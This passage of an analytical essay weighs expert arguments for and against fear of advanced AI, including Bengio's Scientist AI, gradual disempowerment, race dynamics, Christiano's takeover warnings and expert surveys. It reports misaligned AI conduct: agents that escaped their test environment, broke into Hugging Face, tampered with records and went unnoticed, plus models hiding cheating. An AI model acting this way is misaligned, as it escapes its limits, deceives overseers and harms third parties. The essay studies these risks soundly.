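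LawZero plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. It also plans to adapt existing models, which is quicker but loses the mathematical guarantees. One risk is that the new method may perform worse than ordinary training. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) observes that attempts at safety by design usually depart far from the standard recipe for the strongest models. Bengio thinks his departs only a little, since it keeps neural networks, the usual training algorithm and much of the same text. He expects the resulting models to reason better than ordinary ones. If he is right, a fair comparison between small models should begin to show it.

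### Why Bengio became more hopeful and still wants a halt

In January 2026 Bengio said his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that three years earlier he had felt "desperate" and had no idea how anyone could fix the problem. In April he told 80,000 Hours that the main reason for the change was about eight months of mathematical work, which had turned his intuitions into precise conditions for safety.

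He said his view had moved "by a big margin", but he did not say where he ended up. He also said he was very confident that people *can* build AI without hidden goals. This would protect people only if somebody builds it in time and the leading developers use it.

Suppose he gives the design a 90% chance of working, a 50% chance of then being ready in time, and a 30% chance of companies then adopting it. The chance of all three is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 13.5%. If a year earlier he had given the design only a 30% chance of working, with the other two estimates the same, the total would have been 4.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could become three times as hopeful about a solution and still think it will probably not succeed.

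Bengio himself has doubts about the later steps. He told Goldman that companies believe they must stay at the frontier to do any good, and that people avoid thoughts that threaten their view of themselves. He said he had avoided such thoughts as a researcher until he considered his children's future. Companies also make their money from agents that do people's work, the kind of system he wants them to stop racing to build.

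Wiblin asked why companies weren't investing in Scientist AI if it might be more capable as well as safer. Bengio answered that companies did not yet understand it, partly because he had not published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to what they already had. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the race might have more reason to gamble on a new method. Bengio found that plausible, but neither of them named such a company.

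Money is a further obstacle, because a full-scale model would cost billions. By April LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors. In July LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia. In September Canada and Germany awarded it C$300 million (about US$216 million), according to The Times of Israel's *‘We’re losing control,’ AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio urges public to be aware*. This is a lot for a research group, but still well short of what a frontier model requires.

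Even if everyone adopted honest AI systems, Bengio would still have some fears, because a dictator could use such a system. He now thinks extreme concentration of power is probably more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent the latter. His optimism is therefore mainly about avoiding loss of control.

Bengio's public warnings became more urgent during 2026. In February he told Transformer, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that AI was still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks. In September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he told AFP that society needed time to put safeguards in place. In a later interview, published by CBS News as *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he called for a stop to "this crazy advance" towards systems that people may not be able to control.

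These calls are consistent with what he said in January, since someone who believes in a safe design has good reason to ask for more time to finish it. But he seems to have become less confident about the timing. In January he thought the work might be done before AI systems became powerful enough to cause terrible problems. After the Hugging Face attack, he told CBS News that he expected trouble sooner than before and that LawZero had moved to shorter-term goals. He still called himself an optimist by nature and compared the task to the quick response to the pandemic.

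In Hampson's profile *Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio also hopes that a "Goldilocks accident" might change people's minds. It would be large enough to wake people up but too small to seriously damage infrastructure or institutions. This is an uncomfortable hope to rely on, since nobody can choose the size of the accident.

### LeCun and the limits of language models

LeCun is hopeful because of what he thinks today's AI cannot do. A large language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and he thinks it does not work out the results of an action before taking it. It also learns mainly from text, which leaves out most of what a child learns by looking at things and handling them. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from all its training text. He concludes that bigger language models will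 not reach human-level intelligence, and that the systems people fear will need an architecture nobody has built yet.

He has also offered a mathematical argument, which assumes that each token has an independent chance e of sending the answer permanently off course. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, an answer of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance of being correct.

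The formula is right, but its assumptions don't fit the agents of 2026. An agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, so it can recover from a mistake. A break-in usually takes many steps that depend on one another, so the attack on Hugging Face is hard to explain if errors make every long task hopeless. OpenAI's agents carried out that attack without authorisation, which also makes it hard to believe that the dangerous kind of AI is still entirely in the future.

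LeCun could reply that these agents are more than language models, because developers have added reinforcement learning, tools and ways to search through possible answers. That may be enough to defend his scientific claim, but it does little to support the hope, because people will have to live with whatever companies build, whether or not it counts as a pure language model.

LeCun's better reply is that software is an unusually easy place to act. Programs give quick feedback and an agent can easily retry, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't undo it, so success at hacking is weak evidence that a system understands the physical world. Leading figures in AI still disagreed at Davos in January 2026 about how near human-level intelligence was (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). But a system could do enormous damage through computers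 alone, so LeCun may be right about human-level intelligence and still be wrong to infer safety from it.

His own alternative, objective-driven AI, is meant to be both more capable and easier to control. He laid out the main parts in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system has a world model, which predicts what would happen after each possible action, and a cost function, which scores the predicted results. It then chooses the action a with the lowest total cost:

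a* = argmin [task cost(a) + guardrail cost(a)].

The task cost measures how far the result would be from what the user asked for. The guardrail cost is a fixed penalty for harm that the system cannot remove. For a household robot, for example, the guardrail cost of moving a knife towards a person would be very high, even if that would get dinner ready much sooner.

The approach has had some success on simple tasks. In 2025 researchers at Meta, where LeCun still worked, trained a world model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of robot data. Robots using it succeeded about 65 to 80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects in new settings. That is good progress for so little robot data, but it is still far from human-level skill.

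Bengio and LeCun propose nearly opposite designs. LeCun would give the machine goals and add guardrails, but Bengio thinks the goals are the source of the danger. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody can list every morally unacceptable act in advance, and that a capable planner could turn a small ambiguity in its instructions into a disaster. For example, a penalty for injuring people might not stop a machine from locking them indoors for their own safety. LeCun expects engineers to find and fix such flaws gradually, much as they made jet engines reliable.

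The comparison with jet engines is reasonable as long as the early failures are small. Jet engines became safe partly because investigators could study crashes and build the next engine differently. They might not be able to do this with an AI system that can resist correction, so LeCun's hope depends on guardrails that work before the system becomes very capable. If he is right about language models, people may have more time to develop those guardrails, but he is also trying to build the kind of AI that would bring that extra time to an end.

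### Change slow enough to manage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even very capable AI would change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity and the internet, which both changed nearly everything. They use "normal" to mean that people can remain in control of the technology and that its effects depend on what people do with it, not that those effects will be minor.

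They distinguish three stages: inventing a method, building products that use it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. Each stage has its own delays. A laboratory might invent a better diagnostic model this year, but somebody has to turn it into a product, test it on patients and get it approved. Hospitals then have to train staff and decide who is responsible when it is wrong. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings and working methods around it.

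Widespread adoption can also be shallow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now well out of date. The difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month counts as a user.

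Their hope depends on three conditions: dangerous uses spread about as slowly as useful ones, people use the time to fix problems, and society can recover from the problems that occur.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. A language model that writes a marketing email cannot easily detect whether the sender is a fraudster. An email provider can see that a new address has sent the same message to a million people, and can block it. They therefore want much of the defence to be outside the model, and they want defenders to have good AI too. They also worry that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

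However, AI developers don't have to wait for hospitals and factories to adopt a new model. They can use it in their own laboratories the day they finish it. Bengio's most urgent request to companies is not to let untrusted AI design its successors, which he thinks they are on course to do. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, capabilities could advance rapidly while the rest of the economy changes slowly. The Hugging Face attack also did not depend on slow institutions adopting anything.

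Narayanan and Kapoor reply that laboratories have bottlenecks too. Many skills depend on knowledge that systems can gain only through use in real organisations, so faster research would not remove every delay. They also distinguish capability from power. A model that plans brilliantly can still do little if its operators limit its permissions, monitor it and keep a way to shut it off. This advice is sensible, but the events of July 2026 suggest that a leading company can fail to follow it well enough.

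In a September 2025 guide to their essay, they answered critics who took "normal" to mean dull or harmless, and others who pointed to the rapid spread of chatbots. They argued that trying a free chatbot is easy, but that slow changes to jobs and organisations determine the economic effect. That November they published a statement of common ground with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has superintelligence arriving within a few years. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody developed strong AGI, and that strong AGI in the near future would not be normal.

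The main disagreement is over whether anyone will soon build AI that can replace people at nearly everything, including AI research. The slow pace of change in offices is good evidence about the economy, but only indirect evidence about whether such AI will be built soon.

Slow change is dangerous too. Bengio told Hampson that he feared a "boiling frog scenario", in which people get used to each small step and never react. Gradual loss of control would happen this way, and forty years would give people more chances to notice it but also more time to lose their skills. Resilience helps only if somebody maintains those skills and pays for them when machines are cheaper.

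### Benefits and past adaptation

Hassabis has unusually good evidence that AI can help people. His company's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins from their chemical sequence, and it earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In 2025, an interviewer on the American programme *60 Minutes* asked him about the end of disease. He said, "I don't see why not," and thought it was possible within about a decade.

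AlphaFold shows that AI can remove one slow step in biology, but curing a disease takes many other slow steps, including trials in which researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. More importantly, a large benefit does not make a disaster less likely. A system that can design new medicines may also be able to design new poisons, and if people lose control of it, they could lose the benefits as well.

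In 2023 Hassabis signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He usually describes himself as a cautious optimist, and his hope depends on people having the time and taking the care to get the technology right.

The usual historical argument for hope is that people feared many earlier technologies and then adapted to them. Hassabis told the Guardian in 2025 that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution – and maybe 10 times faster". If so, the Industrial Revolution is a poor reason for confidence. Unions, factory laws and public health systems took generations to develop, and many workers had miserable lives in the meantime. At ten times the speed, a change that took eighty years would take eight. The historical record is also biased, because nobody would be here to write about a technology that had killed everyone.

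Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online education company Coursera, has a more specific reason for confidence. He argued in 2024 that safety is a property of applications rather than of the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a food blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and he thinks governments should regulate those uses instead of the motor. In early 2026, to counter what he saw as hype, he also proposed a stricter test for AGI, which would require a computer to do several days of real work as well as a skilled professional.

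Ng's distinction works well for tools. Banning motors because somebody could put one in a bomb would be silly. But an AI agent, unlike a motor, partly chooses what it does. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorisation, so rules about permitted applications would not have been enough. Ng could reply that the application included the agents' surroundings, such as their network access, which OpenAI should have controlled better. That would be a fair answer, but it returns some responsibility to the developer, whose models he would rather leave unregulated.

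Fei-Fei Li has more faith in people than in the technology. In a 2025 essay on spatial intelligence, she wrote that AI is "developed by people, used by people, and governed by people". This is true today, but researchers disagree about whether people will still be able to govern advanced AI. Her statement is therefore better read as a goal she sets for developers than as a prediction.

Before the Paris AI summit that year, Li also said that policy should rest on "science, not science fiction". That good standard can count against hope as well as fear. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that several risks had been only theoretical a year earlier, and that researchers had since seen early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of testing in leading models. These signs don't show that people will lose control of advanced AI, but anyone who was calm in 2025 because there was no such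 evidence now needs a different reason to stay calm.

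## Testing the reasons for fear

A misaligned superintelligence might seize control from people, or people might gradually hand control to AI. Competition could make either outcome more likely, because it gives companies a reason to continue even when they see the danger. Someone who rejects one of these arguments can still accept the others.

### Yudkowsky and Soares on superintelligence

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their argument is roughly as follows.

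1. AI progress has no natural ceiling at human level, so developers who keep going will eventually build systems that outthink people at nearly everything.
2. Because developers train these systems instead of designing them, they don't choose the goals that a system ends up with, and they can't read those goals off afterwards.
3. Training a system to succeed at long, hard tasks makes it pursue its goals persistently.
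4. A capable enough system would pursue them at people's expense, because people use resources that it could use and might switch it off or build a rival.
5. People would lose the conflict.
6. Nobody would be left to correct the mistake and try again.

They support the second step with a comparison to evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors a taste for sweet food because sweetness was a good guide to nourishment, which helped them pass on their genes. But their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, an AI system's goals could match its developers' wishes during training and then differ from them once the system had options it didn't have in training.

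In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares describes AI systems that have escaped human control, have a goal that more computers would help them reach, and don't care about people. He expects such systems to bear people no malice but still make the world uninhabitable for them, much as a builder destroys an anthill without hating the ants.

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the first step. He thinks the argument treats intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit, when any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn many facts only by observation and experiment. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the trend will eventually pass human level. This is a good answer to the claim that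 superintelligence makes no sense, but it doesn't fully answer the point about experiments. The need to run them could slow a superintelligent system a great deal, particularly in biology.

The sixth step, that developers get no second attempt, is the most frightening, but it doesn't make the conclusion nearly certain. A first parachute jump allows no second attempt either, and almost everyone survives it. The near-certainty comes from the claim that whatever developers learn from weaker systems won't work on the first one strong enough to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to take over, so those tests don't show how it would act once it could.

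Several reviewers accept that the danger is serious but reject this step. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it relies on a sudden jump in capability. If each system is only slightly stronger than the last, developers can test their methods on a system very similar to the next one. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research, expects people to have a lot of help from weaker AI systems by the time anyone builds a superintelligence. The philosopher Will MacAskill criticised the comparison with evolution because developers can inspect their systems, test them in strange situations and correct them partway through, and nothing in evolution did this. He also argued that alignment comes in degrees, so an imperfectly aligned system need not want to take over.

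Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that developers would have to trust the weaker systems before relying on their help, and that a long series of small steps helps only if someone stops when a test goes badly. Both points are fair, but showing how the methods could fail doesn't establish that they almost certainly would. The reviewers' objections are enough to weaken the claim that everyone will die to the claim that everyone might, which is still a strong reason for caution.

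*The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, an October 2025 opinion article in The New York Times, criticizes the book for depending on philosophy and "sensationalist fables". Its author nonetheless found professional evaluators' test results just as scary. Those results are a better basis for the argument because other people can repeat a test.

The most useful evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares would come from training a chosen goal into a model and checking whether the goal survives in much more capable successors. The testers would need to be independent, use situations very unlike the training, and make sure the models couldn't recognise a test. If the goal repeatedly survived, the second step would be considerably weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that results from weak systems aren't evidence about strong ones, but then they couldn't cite the bad behaviour of today's models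 in their favour either.

### Losing control without a revolt

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because these systems cannot run without people. A government funded by income tax, for example, needs healthy and educated workers. Laws and votes also protect people, but much of their force comes from the need for people's cooperation.

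AI could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues describe firms and governments handing over more and more work to AI, until most tax revenue comes from automated companies, which can also afford to lobby for rules that suit them. People have less money and bargaining power, so they find it harder to change those rules. The researchers stress that these losses reinforce one another, since economic power brings political influence and both shape what people read and believe.

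The harm comes from the combined effect of millions of ordinary requests, such as a manager asking for lower costs, so a technical solution to alignment would not prevent it.

The argument assumes that AI will be able to replace people in nearly every important role, and that formal rights will be too weak to protect them afterwards. The second assumption is easier to doubt. Most pensioners no longer work, yet many governments treat them generously because they vote. Norway gets much of its income from oil and still serves its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil. Other oil states, with weaker institutions, have often ignored their people. So the outcome probably depends on how strong a country's institutions are before its government stops needing workers.

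This kind of risk worries Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call extinction warnings sincere but wrong in AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*. They fear a slow decay of institutions, and credit the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh with the term "accumulative risk" for it. For example, chatbots send far fewer readers to news sites than search engines do, which speeds up the decline of journalism. Like Bengio, they fear that people will get used to this decay.

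Lost skills could make the process harder to reverse. John DeNero, who teaches computer science at Berkeley, has noticed that students turn to AI sooner and spend less time solving problems on their own. He told WIRED, as Mediafax reports, that a generation could miss out on basic academic knowledge if schools take ten years to adapt. Mediafax also mentions a Stanford study that found a 19% shortfall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. These are small early signs that firms need some people less and that some people are learning less. They don't show that governments have begun to neglect anyone, and they aren't permanent.

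If wages shrink as a share of national income while governments keep up services for people without work, then government support depends less on people's labor than Kulveit and colleagues think. It would also count against their argument if a government or large company took an important decision back from AI and didn't fall behind as a result. One country doing this would be only weak evidence, because the argument is about how competition affects all countries over decades.

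### Why companies might race towards a danger they can see

Two companies in a race can make choices that leave both worse off. Suppose the winner gets a prize worth 10, and each company loses 50 if there is an AI disaster. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of disaster is 2%. A company that rushes alone has a 90% chance of winning but raises the risk to 6%. If both rush, each again has an even chance of winning, but the risk is 10%. Each payoff in the table is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it, minus the expected loss from disaster.

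| | Company B is careful | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −2, B gets 6 |
| Company A rushes | A gets 6, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 2 by rushing, and the same is true for B. So both rush and get nothing, although both could have had 4 if neither had rushed.

The result changes if the companies fear disaster enough. Rushing always raises a company's expected winnings by 4 and the risk of disaster by four percentage points. If a company counts disaster as a loss of more than 100, which is ten times the prize, the extra risk outweighs the gain, and a selfish company should be careful even if its rival rushes. A chief executive who thinks AI might kill everyone, including his own children, should surely rate that as more than ten times worse than losing the race.

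Competition for money explains why people who aren't very afraid would rush. Those who are very afraid usually rush because they think a rival's victory would be more dangerous than their own. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned in September 2026 that Anthropic believes nobody else will act responsibly, so it must do the job itself. Every company can believe this about itself, though it can't be true of all of them.

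Anthropic used similar reasoning earlier in the year, when it dropped a promise to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious companies would dominate the industry. This may be true, but Anthropic profits from the argument, and outsiders have little way to check it.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about similar pressures. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Seventeen expected companies or governments to keep more of the models best at coding and research for their own use, often to avoid helping competitors. If they are right, the race would also become harder to observe. The sample is small and probably tilted towards people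 who find the subject important, since most of the 182 researchers invited did not take part and Douglas and Krueger had both co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Companies began to talk about coordination in 2026. In July, more than 1,000 technology employees, including Amodei, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown, and in September Amodei called on the industry to pace its progress. OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August, and in September it decided not to release a new model because of safety concerns. These decisions delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, so competition doesn't determine everything a company does.

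However, OpenAI made them by itself, after problems with its own systems. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released newer models by November. It also mentions OpenAI's "somewhat embedded evaluators", outside examiners with access to the company's work, who could eventually be important. In the example above, A would rush even if it knew that B was being careful, so information alone doesn't help. But companies make such choices repeatedly, so A could promise to be careful for as long as an examiner confirmed that B was too. By November 2026 the companies had some of the inspection that such a deal would require, but they had not made one.

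Governments could impose one, but Prothom Alo describes the United States as firmly against global regulation that might hold back innovation. Yoshua Bengio told WIRED that the United States and China, like companies, are racing for dominance.

The race argument would look much weaker if several leading developers accepted a limit that required a large sacrifice, and kept to it when one of them could have gained by cheating. Signing a statement of concern requires almost no sacrifice, so even a statement with many signatures is poor evidence either way.

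### Christiano's reasons for urgency

In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, Paul Christiano combined misaligned goals, fast progress and the race as reasons for fear. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, which works on a backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, but in the lectures he spoke only for himself.

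In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), which publishes the lectures with an introduction, Christiano's main claim is that there is a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would have as little chance as one person against the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but his claim doesn't depend on that, because he would consider it terrible for people to permanently lose self-government even if everyone lived.

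Christiano starts from the fact that developers train AI systems by rewarding high scores. This favours whatever gets a high score, including cheating. If developers penalise cheating, some systems learn to hide it better. His next step, according to Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026), is that a system comes to see the rules, and the people who enforce them, as obstacles to its task. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody can predict what a trained system will want. Christiano's prediction that it will want something like a high score is more specific and easier to test.

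His urgency comes from the speed of recent progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports two of his examples. On a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, AI systems produced acceptable work less than 2% of the time a year ago and about 40% of the time now. He also said AI had advanced more in mathematics in October than in the previous decade.

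He fears that the same could happen in AI research. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he acknowledges that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. But companies are investing far more money and effort in automating machine learning than mathematics.

If AI systems begin to improve AI research, progress could speed up or slow down. Suppose a company needs twelve months to build the next generation. If each generation then takes half as long as the one before, five generations take about 23 months. If the problems get harder faster than the researchers improve, and each generation takes 20% longer, five take more than seven years. Christiano recently raised, from one half to about two-thirds, his probability that the acceleration would sustain itself, though he admitted that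 the data were poor.

Some of the best data are also private. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent weeks at Anthropic and examined its internal records. According to Christiano, they reached a conclusion similar to his but could not publish the results behind it. Their review is better than relying on the company's word, but other researchers can't check the calculation.

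Christiano doubts that people could simply slow down once the danger was obvious. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano worried that thieves could steal a powerful model, or the methods for building it, while its developer waited. The developer would then face a competitor with the same model and less interest in safety. Christiano therefore wants companies to slow down now, while they improve their security and ability to notice trouble. In the third lecture he asked for more transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

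The weakest step in the argument is from cheating on a task to wanting lasting control of the world. Zvi, who is very worried about AI himself, lists several ways the story could end better. A system might get its high score and lose interest, or decide that a takeover was too risky, or people might notice and intervene in time. Christiano can reply that a system which has cheated has a reason to stop anyone from undoing the result. That is a plausible motive for more cheating, but protecting a test score is a much weaker motive for taking over a government.

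His claims about speed are easier to check because they concern the next year or two. If companies let AI systems do most of their research and the overall pace barely changes by the end of 2027, his case for urgency will be much weaker. His claim about motive would be weaker if penalties for cheating reliably stopped it, even where nothing suggested that the model's work would be checked. We would learn very little from a year without a takeover, since even someone who puts the risk at 10% expects no takeover nine times out of ten.

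### What the incidents of 2026 support

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security problems got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own. Fakti reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had not designed them to work together in this way. Singal writes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI did not notice the problem until Hugging Face reported it.

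This is strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents for a while without knowing it. It also supports the first part of Christiano's argument, because the agents tried to do well on the evaluation by unauthorised means. According to Infobae's account of his lecture, they also tampered with records. Such behaviour has now happened outside artificial experiments, which someone could reasonably have denied before 2026.

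The incident does not show that the agents wanted power for its own sake or had anything against people. In Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a journalist argues that the agents were only doing what they had been told to do, which was to pass a test, and warns against attributing intentions to them. This is a good correction to stories about a machine rebellion, but it doesn't make the incident reassuring. OpenAI did not tell the agents to attack another company, and many alignment researchers fear exactly this kind of behavior, in which a system does enormous harm in order to follow a narrow instruction.

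Christiano thinks the attack followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and did not aim for complete control. Those exceptions are very large, so the attack is poor evidence that a takeover is coming. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quotes him telling reporters in October that such incidents had caused "very small-scale harms" but that much more powerful systems might cause irreversible ones.

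The harm was limited partly because the agents had limited abilities. International Business Times notes that the 2026 safety report chaired by Bengio found that the AI systems then in use could not take control of humanity. People discovered the July attack, studied it and changed how they tested agents, so in this case they had a second chance. Researchers who expect gradual progress can count that as evidence for their view. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the company learned of the attack from its victim, and that a more capable group of agents might have hidden it from both.

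The incident is therefore much better evidence about companies than about superintelligence. People who already expected careless testing should change their view of extinction only a little, while those whose hope depended on leading laboratories keeping their agents contained should change theirs a lot.

### Khlaaf's demand for measurable evidence

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks extinction claims fail the scientific test of falsifiability. "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments," she told CNN, in the article that Scripps News carried. She also warns, in remarks quoted by Mediafax, that using AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures. She wants people to judge that kind of danger by rigorous technical assessment, and complains that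 they often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon who has a doctorate in microbiology, asks for a chain of physical evidence before governments make laws. He says that designing a dangerous virus on a computer would be only one step. He compares the rest to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the build. He adds that designs for chemical weapons have been public for years, but laws and controls on supplies have kept the weapons rare.

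Soares thinks these details miss the point, because a superintelligence would find methods that people can't foresee. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP, in the article that Prothom Alo published, that if chimpanzees were asked how humans could wipe them out, they probably couldn't name all the right ways. This argument is a sound reason not to feel safe after blocking three or four known routes, but it also protects Soares's claim from any objection. If someone shows that AI can't reach nuclear weapons, he can say that it won't need them, and he can answer any other safeguard the same way.

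Extinction has no precedent and can't leave evidence before it happens, as defenders of these fears usually point out, but the separate steps towards it do leave evidence. Researchers can measure whether models cheat, whether they hide it, how fast AI research is moving and whether agents can escape from a test. Khlaaf's objection is therefore strongest against the claim that superintelligence would find some unimaginable way to win, and much weaker against Christiano's claims about training and speed.

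Common Dreams (2025) carried an article about extinction scenarios that suggests further things to measure. Its authors concluded that an AI system would need all four of the following:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control of key physical systems, such as nuclear launch or chemical manufacturing
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to survive without people to maintain it

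Soares would reject the first condition, since he expects people to die as a side effect of some other goal. The other three are still useful as warning signs. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reports that RAND researchers judged in 2025 that AI could not then cause the use of nuclear weapons, because command systems had strict safeguards. They added that this could change if governments brought AI into the chain of decisions. A government's own officials, at least, could see whether it had done this. People could also observe when robots become able to run power stations and chip factories without human workers. Until then, a system that needed electricity for its own plans would have a strong reason to keep some people alive.

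In 1942, researchers on what became the Manhattan Project investigated in advance whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could produce it, so the fire would die out. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recounts this episode and asks people who warn about AI to show the same discipline.

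The comparison is fair, but it applies to AI companies too. Before going ahead, Bethe and his colleagues looked for a positive reason to think the atmosphere wouldn't burn, rather than relying on the lack of proof that it would. They could find one because they understood the physics. Nobody has an equivalent theory for predicting a trained AI system's goals. By the 1942 standard, people who warn of extinction should propose a testable mechanism, but companies that plan to build superintelligence should also show by calculation that it is safe, which they can't yet do.

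People also announce refutations too early. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that in late 2025, after the disappointing launch of GPT-5, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". One weak product launch could not prove that, and progress in 2026 was very fast. His claim would have deserved more respect if he had said before the launch what result would change his mind. The same goes for people who see every new incident as proof of approaching doom.

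Better evidence might not change policy much either. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank, which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. There were precedents for the danger, experts had estimates, and adequate preparation would have cost most countries one or two dollars per person a year. Governments had still mostly failed to prepare when Covid-19 emerged months later.

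## Putting a probability on the outcome

Most claims about what "AI experts" think of the danger go back to a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 took part. It asked them to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to judge how that would turn out for humanity. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), report that 68% thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one. Yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

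### What different groups have answered

AI Impacts also asked 1,321 of the participants how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 16.2% and compares it with the 50.5% average from a self-selected Harvard audience on a similar question.

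AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited replied, and that the analysis covers 1,580 of them. On the same question the mean rose slightly, to 18.3%, but the median doubled to 10%.

The median could double from 5% to 10% without many people changing their minds, because people prefer round numbers when they guess a probability. Many choose 5% or 10%, and few choose 7%. In 2023, about 47% of the answers to questions like this one were 10% or higher, just short of half, so the median was 5%. In the next survey, 51% of the answers were that high, so the median rose to 10%.

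People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher probabilities. In February 2026 the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

The lowest estimates come from practised forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned 88 "superforecasters", who have unusually good records on shorter-term questions. Grace and colleagues report that the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%. AI specialists in the same study gave 3%.

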